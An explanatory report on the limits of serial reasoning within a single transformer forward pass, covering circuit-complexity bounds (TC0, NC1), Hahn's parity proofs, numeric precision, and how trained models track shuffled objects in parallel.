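# Fixed computation per token and the limits of serial reasoning in transformers

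## How a transformer computes each token

A transformer is a neural network that processes text as a sequence of tokens, each a word or part of a word. The design was introduced in 2017 and underlies essentially all large language models now in use. These models write one token at a time. The model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Researchers call one run of the network, from input to output, a forward pass. Every pass goes through the same number of layers, however hard the next token is to work out. This limits how many successive reasoning steps, each depending on the result of the one before, a model can complete before it writes anything.

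The ceiling matters for safety as well as capability, because if long reasoning has to pass through text that the model writes, people can read that text. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, describes monitoring this text as an important safeguard for AI.

### One token's path through the network

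If the prompt is "The capital of France is" and each word is one token, the model first turns each token into a vector, a list of d numbers. It looks up a learned vector for the word and adds a second vector that encodes the word's position. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, a survey of the theory (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026), writes this embedding step as x = WE(w) + PE(i), for word w at position i. The model now has five vectors, and it works only on these until the very end.

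The vectors then go through L layers, one after another. Each layer begins with attention, the only operation that moves information between positions. The layer multiplies the vector at each position by learned matrices to produce three vectors, a query, a key and a value. To update the position of "is", the layer takes the dot product of the query at "is" with the key at each of the five positions and divides each by the square root of the number of entries in a key. The softmax function then turns the five scores into weights that sum to one, by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The result is the sum of the five values, each multiplied by its weight. If "France" has a large weight, most of the result comes from the value at "France". A layer runs several of these computations, called attention heads, in parallel and adds their results to the vector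 that was already at the position.

The rest of the layer is a feedforward network, which treats each position on its own. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, sets the negative numbers to zero, multiplies by a second matrix and again adds the result to what was there. (Real models also rescale the numbers along the way, and they add some constants.)

After layer L, the model uses only the vector at the last position to predict the next token. A final matrix converts that vector into one score for each token in the vocabulary, and another softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Nothing is random until the program samples a token from those probabilities, most likely "Paris" in this case. The program then appends the token to the text and begins the next pass.

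### Where information can and cannot go

Models that generate text apply a mask to attention so that each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. Kolaitis and Sengupta express the mask by setting the score for every later position to minus infinity, which makes its weight zero. The vector that leaves layer 7 at position 20 therefore depends only on the vectors that left layer 6 at positions 1 to 20. Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026), in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, draw this as a grid, with tokens from left to right and layers from bottom to top. Each block receives input only from blocks below it or below and to its left.

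Every move to the right in the grid also climbs a layer, so no route can have more than L moves, however long the text is. Older recurrent networks, by contrast, pass a state from one token to the next within the same layer, so the chain of steps grows with the text.

Because earlier positions never draw on later ones, their vectors stay the same as the text gets longer. Programs therefore store the keys and values from every layer and position in a key-value cache, and compute only the new position at each pass. When the model processes "Paris" after "France", layer 40 can use the layer-40 keys and values for "France", which reflect whatever the first 39 layers computed there. Layer 10 can use only the layer-10 keys and values, which reflect nine layers of computation. If layer 35 produces a useful result about "France", the first 35 layers cannot use it at any later token.

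Mozer and colleagues illustrate the problem with a 2025 exchange with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model. They told it that Fred had taken the day off, pulled out his fishing pole and driven to the bank, and asked whether he should wear boots or sandals. The model gave advice for a river bank. When they then asked whether Fred would find a cash machine at this bank, it answered that this was highly likely. In the explanation they favour, the network settles on the river meaning only in its deeper layers, so the shallow layers at later tokens still work from an ambiguous "bank". This explanation comes from experiments by Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun on a smaller model, Gemma 2 9B. The exchange is an imperfect example because the model's first answer contained the words "river bank", which then entered the network at the bottom, where every layer could use them. Mozer and colleagues also report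 that the model sometimes answered correctly and that newer models make the mistake much less often.

Only the sampled token passes from the top of the network back to the bottom, and it carries little information. One model that Brown-Cohen and colleagues use as an example has a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, so a single token can carry about 17 bits, while the vector used to compute it has 2,048 numbers. Even so, feeding tokens back repeatedly lets a transformer compute much more, so this report discusses written reasoning separately later.

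### What "fixed computation per token" means

The designers choose the number of layers and training sets the weights. Both then stay the same for every token, and the amount of arithmetic per token is nearly constant. Each weight in a matrix takes about two operations, one to multiply it by a number and one to add the product to a sum. A model that uses 10 billion parameters for a token therefore performs about 20 billion operations on it.

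Many models, however, use only some of their parameters for each token. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has many alternative feedforward networks, called experts, and a small component selects a few of them for each token. The example model has 64 experts per layer and applies 8, so 11.4 billion of its 91.3 billion parameters are active for any one token, which takes about 23 billion operations. The active weights vary from token to token, but their number and the number of layers (28) stay fixed.

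Attention is the part of the computation that varies from token to token. Each head computes 100 scores at position 100 and 100,000 at position 100,000. A token late in a long document therefore takes more arithmetic than an early one, but almost all the extra work happens in parallel. Brown-Cohen and colleagues broke Gemma 3, a family of open Google models, down into elementary operations on at most two numbers each and looked for the longest chain of dependent operations. For a text of T tokens, the chain in the largest model, with 27 billion parameters, has at most 11,322 + 20 · log₂ T operations. The logarithm appears because adding T numbers in pairs halves how many remain each round, so the sum takes about log₂ T rounds. The bound is 11,662 operations at the model's maximum text length, and doubling the text adds 20.

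These figures are upper bounds, and a better arrangement of the same computation might be shallower. Still, they show that a layer does much more than one simple step. A model with 100 layers is not limited to 100 additions, and nobody can tell from the layer count how many steps of human-sized reasoning fit into a pass.

None of these quantities depends on how hard the token is to predict. The token after "The capital of France is" and the token after "The 5,000th prime number is" get the same number of layers. The exceptions are some looped models, which vary how often they apply a layer and are discussed later.

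### Total computation and serial depth

Suppose a town has 100 boxes of ballots to count, each an hour's work. One clerk needs 100 hours. A hundred clerks need one hour and a few minutes more to combine their subtotals, because they can add them in pairs, then add those sums in pairs, and finish in seven rounds. Now send the same clerks on a treasure hunt with 100 clues, where each clue gives the location of the next and reaching it takes an hour. One clerk needs 100 hours, and so do a hundred clerks. (They could split up and search the whole town, but that shortens the chain only by doing a great deal more work.)

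Both jobs involve 100 hours of total computation, but they differ in serial depth, which is the length of the longest chain of operations in which each needs the result of the one before. A forward pass suits the ballots because the model can work on thousands of positions at once at each layer. The number of layers matters most for the treasure hunt, and the size of the forward pass helps little.

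A transformer with 100 layers processes all the positions of a prompt together, layer by layer, so its first output token comes at the end of a chain of at most 100 layers, however long the prompt is. That token then enters the first layer for the next pass, which can add another 100 layers to the chain. By the time the model has generated 1,000 tokens, the chain can be 1,000 × 100 = 100,000 layers long. Reading a 1,000-token prompt takes about as much arithmetic as generating 1,000 tokens, but the maximum depth is a thousand times smaller. The chain reaches its maximum length only if each token carries information that the next pass needs, so 1,000 tokens of pleasantries would use little of the available depth.

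We often can't tell whether a problem needs a long chain of steps. *Bipartite matching is in NC!* (Aaronson, 2026) describes a case that had been open since the 1980s. The problem is to decide whether n men and n women can all pair off with willing partners, given a list of who is willing to date whom. A standard algorithm solves this in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The open question was whether many processors working in parallel could finish far sooner, in time polynomial in the logarithm of n. In June 2026 Chatterjee, Ghosh, Gurjar, Raj and Thierauf posted a paper arguing that they can, and Aaronson finds the claim credible. So if the usual method for a task takes a long chain of steps, that is only weak evidence that every method must.

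### Circuits and the classes AC0, TC0, NC1 and P

Theorists compare transformers with circuits to prove results about depth. A circuit is a network of gates without loops, where each gate computes a simple function of its input bits. The size of a circuit is how many gates it has, and the depth is how many of them lie on the longest route from any input to the output. With one processor per gate, the depth is also the time the circuit takes. Each circuit accepts inputs of only one length, so theorists consider a family of circuits, one for each input length n, and ask how size and depth grow with n. They normally require the size to be polynomial in n. Without that limit, depth would mean little for hard problems, because a circuit of exponential size can contain a table of all the answers.

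A circuit class is the set of problems that a given kind of circuit can solve. Four classes matter for transformers, and each contains the one before it. AC0 circuits use AND, OR and NOT gates with any number of inputs, and their depth must stay constant as the input grows. TC0 adds majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1 and so make it possible to count. NC1 limits gates to at most two inputs but lets the depth grow in proportion to the logarithm of the input length. With two-input gates, just combining 1,000 bits takes 10 levels, and combining a million takes 20. P is the class of problems that an ordinary sequential computer can solve in polynomial time, with no further limit on the number of sequential steps.

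Mathematicians have proved only the lowest of these gaps. AC0 is strictly smaller than TC0, because constant-depth, polynomial-size circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates cannot compute the majority function. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) describes the separation of constant-depth from logarithmic-depth circuits as widely believed but unproven. Kolaitis and Sengupta point out that no one has even ruled out that TC0 equals P. If they were equal, a constant number of parallel rounds would suffice for every problem in P, which hardly anyone expects. But the available proof techniques are weak. According to *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026), strong lower bounds are missing even for threshold circuits (those with majority-type gates) of depth three.

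This matters because a forward pass stays within TC0, under the assumptions in the next section. If someone uses that fact to claim that no transformer can solve some problem in NC1 or P in a single pass, the claim also depends on the belief that the problem lies outside TC0.

The belief that TC0 differs from NC1 could be proved or disproved sooner than seemed likely a year ago. In November 2026 Anthropic released a computer-checked proof of VP ≠ VNP, a long-standing conjecture about circuits that add and multiply polynomials. Lance Fortnow explains in *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the result does not carry over to circuits that work on bits, and he considers a proof of P ≠ NP still far out of reach. A day later Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, reviewed a series of such results from OpenAI and Anthropic and wrote that he now feels a proof of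 P ≠ NP is not far off. Neither reports a proof that TC0 differs from NC1, and the question appears to be still open as of late November 2026.

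## What one forward pass can and cannot compute

By 2019 several researchers had suggested that because transformers do not process their input sequentially, they must have limits that recurrent networks lack. *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (Hahn, 2019) gave the first proofs. Later researchers replaced Hahn's main assumption with more realistic ones and found a higher limit, which still holds for any fixed number of layers.

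### Hard attention and parity

Hahn's main example is parity, the question of whether a string of bits contains an even or an odd number of 1s. Computing it takes almost no memory, because someone reading left to right only has to remember "even" or "odd" and switch at every 1. But flipping any single bit changes the answer. Parity also comes up in logic, where a statement preceded by several "not"s keeps its truth value if the number of "not"s is even.

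Hahn analysed a simplified transformer with hard attention, in which each head copies the value from the position with the highest score instead of averaging over all positions. He proved that no such transformer can compute parity at every input length, whatever its weights.

The proof fixes a few of the bits in advance so that each head's output depends on only a few of the bits that remain free. For a given head in the first layer, it ranks the positions by the highest score each could reach under any value of its bit. If a bit near the top of the ranking is fixed to the value that earns its high score, the head will never select a position below it, so only a few free bits can affect the head's output. A small set of fixed bits has to limit the heads at all n positions in this way. Hahn shows that such a set exists by fixing bits at random and proving that the probability of success is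 above zero.

Every vector that leaves layer 1 then depends on a limited number of bits. The same argument applies to each later layer, up to layer L. The final output therefore depends on at most c bits, where c does not grow with n, although 90% of the bits (or any other fraction below 100%) are still free. Once n is large enough, at least one free bit has no effect on the output. Flipping it changes the parity but not the transformer's answer, so the transformer must be wrong in one of the two cases.

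Furst, Saxe and Sipser had used a similar method in 1984 to prove that AC0 circuits cannot compute parity. Hahn also applied his method to brackets, and showed that hard-attention transformers cannot check whether every bracket in a string has a partner when nesting is unlimited. According to *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages* (2021), D + 1 layers of hard attention are enough for this check if the brackets never nest more than D deep.

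Hahn proved a much weaker result for soft attention, which real models use. Changing one bit before the last position in an input of length n moves the vector that determines the model's answer by at most a constant divided by n. The model therefore cannot give opposite answers with high confidence to two long strings that differ only in one such bit. It could still answer both correctly by a small margin, so the result limits confidence but not accuracy. The result also assumes that no step magnifies small differences without limit. Real models include layer normalisation, which divides a vector by the standard deviation of its entries and so magnifies differences when that deviation is small. In 2022, Chiang and Cholak used layer normalisation to construct a transformer that computes parity (recounted in Hahn and Rofin, 2024, *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*).

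### From layers to a circuit of constant depth

Parity is easy for a circuit that can count. For each number k, one gate tests whether at least k of the input bits are 1. The next level picks out the exact count, and a final gate checks whether that count is odd. Parity is therefore in TC0, though not in AC0. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that transformers with soft attention also stay inside TC0.

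The assumption of log precision means that, for an input of n tokens, each number in the network has at most a constant times log n bits, written O(log n). A vector has a fixed number of entries, so a whole vector also has O(log n) bits. For a million tokens, log₂ n is about 20. A vector of this size can hold the positions of a few tokens, but not a copy of the entire input.

With vectors this short, a circuit can replace any operation on a single vector with a table. A vector of c · log₂ n bits has 2^(c · log₂ n) = n^c possible values, so with 1,000 tokens and c = 2 the table has a million rows. The circuit applies NOT gates first, then uses one AND gate to match each row and one OR gate to produce each bit of the result, so it has three levels however complicated the operation is. The feedforward network becomes one of these tables.

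Attention takes more work because it draws on all n positions. To update one position, the circuit

1. computes the n scores side by side, each from a table (three levels);
2. adds the n scores to get the total for softmax (s levels);
3. divides each score by the total and multiplies it by that position's vector, again from tables (three levels);
4. adds the n results (s levels);
5. applies the feedforward network and whatever else the layer contains (three levels).

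The two sums involve n numbers at once, so a table for them would be far too large. Gates that count can do the job, because they can add n short numbers in a fixed number of levels, s. One layer thus takes 9 + 2s levels. The embedding at the start takes another three, and a transformer with L layers becomes a circuit of depth 3 + (9 + 2s) · L. For 100 layers the depth is 903 + 200s, and it is the same for a thousand tokens as for a billion. Longer inputs make the circuit wider but no deeper. (The depth that Brown-Cohen and colleagues found for Gemma 3 does grow slightly with length, because they did not allow operations on many numbers at once.)

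The circuits are also uniform, meaning a single program with very little memory can write out the circuit for any input length n. This prevents anyone from building answers into the circuit for a particular length.

The proof assumes little about attention except that all positions can be updated at the same time. Merrill and Sabharwal speculate that any architecture that runs as well in parallel will face a similar limit, which they call the parallelism tradeoff. Developers depend on parallel computation to train models on enormous amounts of text, so avoiding the limit could be expensive.

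Circuits in TC0 can still do a lot of useful work, such as adding or multiplying a long list of numbers, dividing, and matching brackets. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) tightened the bound in a follow-up paper, *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers*, by translating every log-precision transformer into one sentence of first-order logic with an added quantifier that means "for at least half of the positions". As a result, for any such transformer and any input, simple formulas define two integers, and the transformer's yes-or-no answer is one particular binary digit of their quotient.

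The translation goes only from transformers to logic, and Merrill and Sabharwal believe that many sentences of this logic have no matching transformer. However, Kolaitis and Sengupta report a result by Li, Liu, Zhou and Ma (2024) that transformers can compute everything in TC0 if the length of their vectors may grow polynomially with the length of the input.

### How much the precision matters

If the number of bits stays constant as the input grows, the limit drops from TC0 to AC0. Kolaitis and Sengupta credit this result to Li and colleagues, among others. The main reason is that averaging over n positions requires weights of 1/n, and a fixed number of bits cannot represent arbitrarily small nonzero numbers. For large enough n, each weight rounds to zero and the head can no longer spread its attention over the whole input.

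Sums in a fixed number format also limit what a transformer can compute, because adding more copies of the same number eventually stops changing the total. In *Encoder–Decoder Transformers*, Ahvonen, Heiman and colleagues (2026) give the example of a tiny format in which 1 + 8 = 8 because it has no 9. They study the original transformer design, which has separate networks for reading and writing, but without information about word positions. They find that such a model can check whether a text contains exactly five a's but not whether it contains more a's than b's.

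Log precision approximates real models better than constant precision does at the lengths people use, at least with 16-bit numbers. Real models do store numbers in a fixed number of bits, but the resulting AC0 limit takes effect only at lengths that depend on the format. By Merrill and Sabharwal's formulas, a head can spread its weights evenly over 2^134 tokens if it stores them in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, over about 67 million in the older float16 format, and over only about 2,048 in an 8-bit format. Constant precision also predicts a failure that researchers have not seen. Transformers with constant precision cannot recognise a run of a's followed by an equally long run of b's at every length, yet trained transformers have learned a harder version with a's, b's and c's.

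The bound still holds at higher precision. In theory, transformers use real numbers with unlimited digits, which might have let them do more. Chiang (2024), in *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0*, proved the bound when the number of bits grows as any polynomial in n, such as n³. The proof can't use tables, since a table for n³ bits would have 2^(n³) rows. But TC0 circuits can add, multiply and divide numbers of that length directly, and the first terms of a power series approximate the exponentials in softmax closely enough. The bound also covers transformers that use exact real numbers, as long as the final score keeps a minimum distance from the borderline between yes and no. That distance can shrink as fast as 2^(−n³), or with any other polynomial in place of n³. Chiang accepts that this precision is far beyond anything practical, but the result means that rounding is not what keeps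 transformers inside TC0.

### Problems that probably lie outside

Theorists use completeness to apply the bound to particular problems. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class can be easily translated into it. If TC0 contained one problem that is complete for NC1, it would contain all of NC1. So if TC0 is smaller than NC1, no transformer can solve such a problem in one pass at every length. The table also uses the classes L, which contains problems that a computer can solve with memory proportional to log n, and NP, which contains problems whose solutions are quick to check.

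| Problem | Outside a single pass if |
|---|---|
| Decide whether a formula such as (0 and not 1) or (not 0 and 1) is true | TC0 ≠ NC1 |
| Decide whether a path joins two points in an undirected graph | TC0 ≠ L |
| Work out the output of a given circuit, or of a sequential program after polynomially many steps | TC0 ≠ P |
| Decide whether a given grammar can produce a given string | TC0 ≠ P |
| Find out whether any choice of true and false values satisfies a formula | TC0 ≠ NP |
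| Compute the permanent of a matrix | no conjecture needed |

The formula example comes from Chiang, who contrasts deciding whether a formula is true with checking whether it is well formed. Checking that a formula is well formed amounts to matching brackets, which a transformer can do. Deciding whether it is true is NC1-complete. The next section covers a related NC1-complete task, following a sequence of shuffles.

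NC1 lies inside L, which lies inside P. If TC0 is smaller than NC1, it is also smaller than L and P, but it could equal NC1 and still be smaller than P. The claim that one pass cannot simulate every sequential program is therefore safer than the claim that it cannot evaluate every formula.

The exception is the permanent, which counts the ways to pair everyone off, given a table of who is willing to date whom. The matching problem in the previous section only required deciding whether such a pairing exists. Uniform TC0 circuits provably cannot compute the permanent, so no log-precision transformer can. This has little bearing on everyday reasoning, though, because the permanent is probably far harder than anything in P, and nobody expects an ordinary program to compute it quickly either.

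For the other rows, a better analysis of transformers might not remove the need for the conjecture. Hahn noted that a proof that soft-attention transformers cannot evaluate all Boolean formulas would also separate TC0 from NC1. Arguments about how much information positions can exchange need no conjecture, but they cover narrower tasks. Merrill and Sabharwal suggest that transformers could also provide evidence against the conjecture. If someone trained a transformer on a problem thought to lie outside TC0, and it then solved much harder instances perfectly, that would hint that the conjecture is wrong.

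### What this implies for a real model

The bound applies to a transformer with fixed weights and inputs that grow without limit. A real model has a maximum input length, perhaps 256,000 tokens, so it can receive only finitely many inputs. In principle, a lookup table of depth three could answer all of them. Merrill and Sabharwal accept that transformers may easily solve problems from their list when n is small, but the theory doesn't establish how small n must be.

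A balanced formula with a million inputs has about 20 levels, since 2^20 is about a million. If a transformer can evaluate one level per layer, a 100-layer model has five times the depth it needs and would run out of layers only beyond 2^100 inputs. A lopsided formula would need to be rearranged first. So a single pass formally can't evaluate formulas of arbitrary length, but the number of layers need not prevent it at any length people use. For a sequential program with no known shortcuts, however, a 100-layer model would have to fit ten steps into each layer to run 1,000 steps, and a thousand into each layer to run 100,000.

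The bound leaves open how large a shallow network must be to solve a problem of a given size. It is fair to object that a theorem about infinitely long inputs has no consequences for any particular model. The table with all the answers is a weak version of that objection, because it would need vastly more rows than a model has weights, but it does show that the required network size is the practical question.

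The usual reply is that the bound predicts how failure grows with input length. On a problem outside TC0, any model with a fixed number of layers must fail at some input length, and adding layers should increase that length. For a problem such as adding a list of numbers, one fixed depth could be enough at every length. Researchers can test this difference, so the theory is useful for more than classifying problems. But the theorem guarantees only that failure comes eventually. Researchers are extrapolating when they expect it to come gradually and at lengths that matter in practice.

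The theorem also rules out only models that are right on every input, not those that are right on most, and simple guesses can often be right. Liu, Baraniuk and Sonkar (2026), in *Circuit Complexity of Hierarchical Knowledge Tracing and Implications for Log-Precision Transformers*, studied a problem called recursive majority. Divide a string of bits into groups of three, replace each group with its majority, and repeat until one bit is left. The problem is in NC1, and nobody has proved that it lies outside TC0. The correct method needs the position of every bit. Yet a small network that received only the share of 1s in the string was right 80.0% of the time for 27 bits and 68.3% of the time for 729 bits.

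### What training finds

The bound covers every possible setting of the weights, but training may not find a setting that computes a given function, even if one exists. For example, some transformers can compute parity, yet researchers who train transformers on it report that learning is difficult and that solutions for short strings fail on longer ones. Recurrent networks learn parity easily.

Hahn and Rofin explain this through average sensitivity, which is the number of bits that would each change the output if flipped alone, averaged over all inputs of length n. Parity has an average sensitivity of n, the highest possible. Majority has an average sensitivity of about √n, because flipping one bit changes the output only when the numbers of 0s and 1s are nearly equal. A function that returns the first bit has an average sensitivity of 1.

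Changing one bit of an n-bit input barely moves the final vector, so a transformer that computes parity has to magnify tiny differences, either with large weights or through layer normalisation. Hahn and Rofin prove that the necessary magnification grows with the length of the input. If the size of the weights is fixed, its average square has to grow almost as fast as √n. But this magnifies every small difference, including any caused by a slight change in the weights.

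Hahn and Rofin's main theorem gives a lower bound on how much a transformer's output changes when its weights undergo a tiny random change. If the outputs are +1 and −1 and the inputs are long enough, the average squared change is at least the average sensitivity divided by the input length n, minus a term that is negligible in wide networks. This bound shrinks towards zero for majority, but for parity it is close to 1, which is the error of a model that always outputs 0. So when a transformer computes parity on long strings, almost no nearby settings of its weights do it well, and Hahn and Rofin argue that training, which changes the weights in small steps, is unlikely to find such a transformer.

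Hahn and Rofin trained small transformers on strings of 4 to 30 bits, ten times for each function and length, and measured sharpness, the damage done by small random changes to the weights. For parity, sharpness rose steadily with length. For majority, the first bit and the average of the bits, it was orders of magnitude lower and barely rose. In runs on 25-bit parity, sharpness jumped at the same moment that the error suddenly dropped. These results fit the theory well, but Hahn and Rofin discarded the runs that never learned the function, so the measurements describe the solutions and not how often training reaches them. The theorem also applies only to very long inputs and to transformers without the mask that text generators use, and it describes the surroundings of a solution rather than the course of training.

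Sensitivity is a separate obstacle from serial depth. Parity needs only a few levels of counting gates, so a model can fail at it even with enough layers. The two obstacles may still have a common cause, since Hahn and Rofin speculate that this brittleness affects any parallel network of bounded depth that learns by gradual adjustment. They removed the brittleness by having the model write down the running parity after each bit. Each new value then depends on only two bits, and sharpness stayed low even for strings of about 300 bits.

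Recursive majority shows how easy it is to confuse the two obstacles. Liu and colleagues trained a separate four-layer transformer on it for each input length. Accuracy fell from 79.7% for 27 bits (a tree with three levels) to 68.4% for 729 bits (six levels). The transformers had probably learned to count the 1s and ignore the tree, because their scores almost exactly match those of the network that received only the share of 1s, even for the smallest tree. Without that comparison, the drop in accuracy would look just like the effect of too little depth. When Liu and colleagues also trained the transformers on the correct values for the smaller trees inside each large one, they reached near-perfect accuracy on trees with three and four levels.

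## Tracking a changing state

State tracking is the task of working out the final state of something after a sequence of updates. For example, a model might read a list of moves that rearrange a row of five cups, labeled A to E, and have to state where each cup ends up. This takes very little memory, because five cups have only 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 possible orders, and a person who follows the moves one at a time has to remember only the current order.

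Five digits describe each move by listing, in order, the old place of each cup in the new row. The move 21345 swaps the first two cups, and 23451 sends the first cup to the end and shifts the others one place to the left. Starting from ABCDE, these two moves give BACDE and then ACDEB. The single move 13452 gives ACDEB directly. Any sequence of moves equals a single move, which shows where every cup ends up. The 120 possible moves, together with the rule for combining them, form the group S5. The word problem of S5 is to find the single move equal to a given sequence, which is called the "word".

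### Why five cups are harder than four

In 1986 David Barrington proved that this problem is as hard as anything in NC1, the class of problems that two-input gates can solve in logarithmic depth. He showed how to rewrite any problem in NC1, such as deciding whether a logical formula is true, as a list of cup moves whose combined effect gives the answer.

The rewriting handles "and" by combining two sequences of moves. The first, P, has the same effect as a move a if one formula is true, and leaves the cups alone if it is false. The second, Q, does the same with a move b for another formula. The combined sequence performs P, then Q, then undoes P, then undoes Q. If either formula is false, its moves have no effect and the rest cancel out. If both are true, the cups go through a, b, a undone and b undone, which need not cancel. With a = 23451 and b = 31524, the result is 41532, which moves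 every cup.

The long sequence therefore moves the cups only when both formulas are true. Like a and b, the resulting move sends the five cups round a single loop, so the whole sequence can serve as P in a larger formula. Each "and" makes the sequence about four times as long, so a formula with log₂ n levels becomes a polynomial number of moves, roughly 4^(log₂ n) = n².

With four cups or fewer, the trick fails because after at most three levels of nesting, the result always leaves the cups where they were. Groups in which enough nesting always has this effect are called solvable. Parity, from the previous section, belongs to the simplest solvable group because its only real move is a switch between "even" and "odd", so the sequence a, b, a undone, b undone always cancels at the first level.

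Solvable groups are easier because counting is enough to handle them. For example, suppose three cups sit at the corners of a triangle, and every move turns the triangle, flips it over, or does both. Whether the number of flips so far is odd or even determines which way up the triangle is. A turn made while it is upside down works in the opposite direction, so each turn gets a plus or minus sign. The remainder when the sum of these signed turns is divided by three gives the triangle's rotation. Both steps are sums, so the problem is in TC0.

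If TC0 is smaller than NC1, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve the five-cup problem in one pass at every length. This holds even if the only moves allowed are the 60 made up of an even number of swaps, which form a group called A5. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) cite a result that a shallow circuit can do no better than guess on long random sequences from A5. They solve the same problem with written steps.

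### Combining moves in pairs

A transformer could follow the cups one move per layer, but it does not have to take the moves one at a time. If it did, each update would push the current order one layer deeper, as Mozer and colleagues describe, and a model with L layers would run out after L moves.

| Stage | Moves |
|---|---|
| Start | 21345, 23451, 12354, 32145, 51234, 13245, 21345, 12435 |
| After round 1 | 13452, 32154, 52134, 21435 |
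| After round 2 | 43125, 25314 |
| After round 3 | 35142 |

Each round combines neighbouring moves. The final move, 35142, puts the cups in the order CEADB. Making the eight moves in turn with five real cups gives the same order. Working from left to right takes seven combinations, one after another. The table also contains seven combinations, but they take three rounds because four can happen at the same time, then two, then one.

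This works because the grouping makes no difference as long as the moves stay in order. The entry 25314 summarises the last four moves and doesn't depend on where the cups stood before them, so it can be computed before the result of the first four is known. As with the ballots in the first section, doubling the number of moves adds only one round.

Attention and feedforward networks suit this method. Once each position holds the combined effect of the last four moves, attention can fetch the vector from four positions earlier, which covers the four moves before those. The feedforward network then looks up the combination in a table of 120 × 120 = 14,400 pairs, and the position now covers eight moves. Every position does this at once, so the model obtains the order of the cups after every move, not only the last. Computer scientists call this a parallel prefix computation.

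The method used for the cups works for any finite automaton, a device with a fixed number of states whose next state depends only on its current state and the next input. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) proved in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* that a transformer can simulate any such automaton over T inputs with depth proportional to log T and a width that does not grow with T.

Their construction needs different weights for different input lengths. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, removed this requirement. They proved that a transformer can repeat the same block of eight layers ⌈log₂ n⌉ times, add nine final layers, and so simulate a given automaton at every length n with one set of weights. (The brackets mean rounding up.) If the layers may differ from one another, 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 of them are enough. A model with 32 layers can therefore follow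 64 cup moves, and one with 80 layers can follow 262,144. (The paper's introduction gives higher figures, 107 and 440,000, because it leaves out the rounding.)

Logarithmic depth is also enough to decide whether a path joins two points in a graph, a problem from the previous section's table. In each round, the model records which pairs of points are connected, covering paths up to twice as long as in the round before. For a graph with n points, the construction uses 18 fixed layers plus two layers repeated ⌈log₂ n⌉ times, and it needs about n³ extra blank tokens as working space. Logarithmic depth probably isn't enough for some other problems, such as working out the output of an arbitrary circuit. That problem is complete for P, so logarithmic depth would be enough for it only if every problem in P could be solved quickly in parallel.

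Widening the model helps far less. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a transformer of fixed depth stays inside TC0 even if the width of its vectors grows polynomially with n. If TC0 is smaller than NC1, a fixed-depth model that tracks the cups would have to widen faster than any polynomial in n, which would be too expensive for long sequences.

### Shortcuts of constant depth

Liu and colleagues call any method a shortcut if its depth grows more slowly than the number of updates. Combining moves in pairs is one, but for some automata the depth need not grow at all. Their proof uses a 1965 theorem by Krohn and Rhodes, which shows that every automaton breaks down into a chain of simple parts, each passing its state to the parts after it. For solvable automata, the only parts are counters that wrap round, like the hours on a clock, and memory cells that keep the last value written. A single layer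 can simulate either kind over the whole input, by averaging over all positions to get a count or by attending to the most recent write to get the contents of a memory cell.

The number of parts depends on the automaton but not on the length of the input. Tracking parity takes one layer. Tracking a counter that moves left or right along a line of squares, and stays put when it hits a wall, takes two layers however long the line is. Liu and colleagues prove that constant depth is impossible for non-solvable automata, which include the five cups, unless TC0 equals NC1.

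A constant depth can still be large. The general bound on depth grows as |Q|² · log |Q|, where |Q| is the number of states. Four cups have 24 possible orders, so the bound is about 2,600 before any constant factor, while combining a million moves in pairs takes 20 rounds. The bound may be far from the best possible, but a constant-depth shortcut does not necessarily need fewer layers at the lengths people use.

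According to *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026), log-precision transformers that spread attention evenly over the highest-scoring positions can solve every solvable word problem and, if TC0 differs from NC1, no others. This is the boundary that Barrington's theorem suggests. It remains open whether log-precision transformers with ordinary softmax attention can also solve every solvable word problem.

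### What trained transformers learn

These constructions prove that suitable weights exist. To test whether training finds them, Liu and colleagues trained small transformers, with 1 to 16 layers, on 19 automata. Each input had 100 random updates, and the model had to give the state after every one. For all 19 automata, including the five cups, at least one network exceeded 99% accuracy on new sequences of the same kind, which were too numerous to memorise. But these results are from the best of 20 runs, and training was so unstable that accuracy sometimes fell during a run.

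The solutions often failed outside the training distribution. For parity, Liu and colleagues trained on strings in which each bit had an even chance of being 1. Accuracy dropped when they tested strings with many more or many fewer 1s, and the errors occurred when the number of 1s had been rare in training. These errors would be expected if the network counted the 1s and had learned which totals are odd only for totals in its training data. Accuracy also fell sharply on sequences longer than those in training. A recurrent network made neither kind of error.

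In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) fine-tuned small language models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families on a million sequences of 100 shuffles, with either three or five objects, and examined the models' internal activations to see which method they use. In one test, they changed the first shuffle and ran the model again. At a chosen layer, they replaced the vectors at the first t positions with those from the original run and checked whether this restored the original answer. This shows which positions still hold information that the answer depends on. If a model combines shuffles in pairs, the number of early positions that no longer matter should roughly double with each layer.

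Li and colleagues found this doubling and no sign that any model worked through the shuffles one at a time. Some models combined neighbouring shuffles. Others first counted the odd shuffles to determine whether the final arrangement was even or odd, which rules out half of the 120 possibilities, and then worked out the rest in pairs. Which method a model learned depended largely on chance, since two training runs that differed only in the order of the examples could produce different methods. Li and colleagues warn that they tested for the outward signs of each method, so the real computation may be more complicated.

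The result for three objects is surprising because counting alone can solve that problem in constant depth, yet the models did not use this method. One operation that can be reused at every layer may be easier to learn than several different operations that have to fit together.

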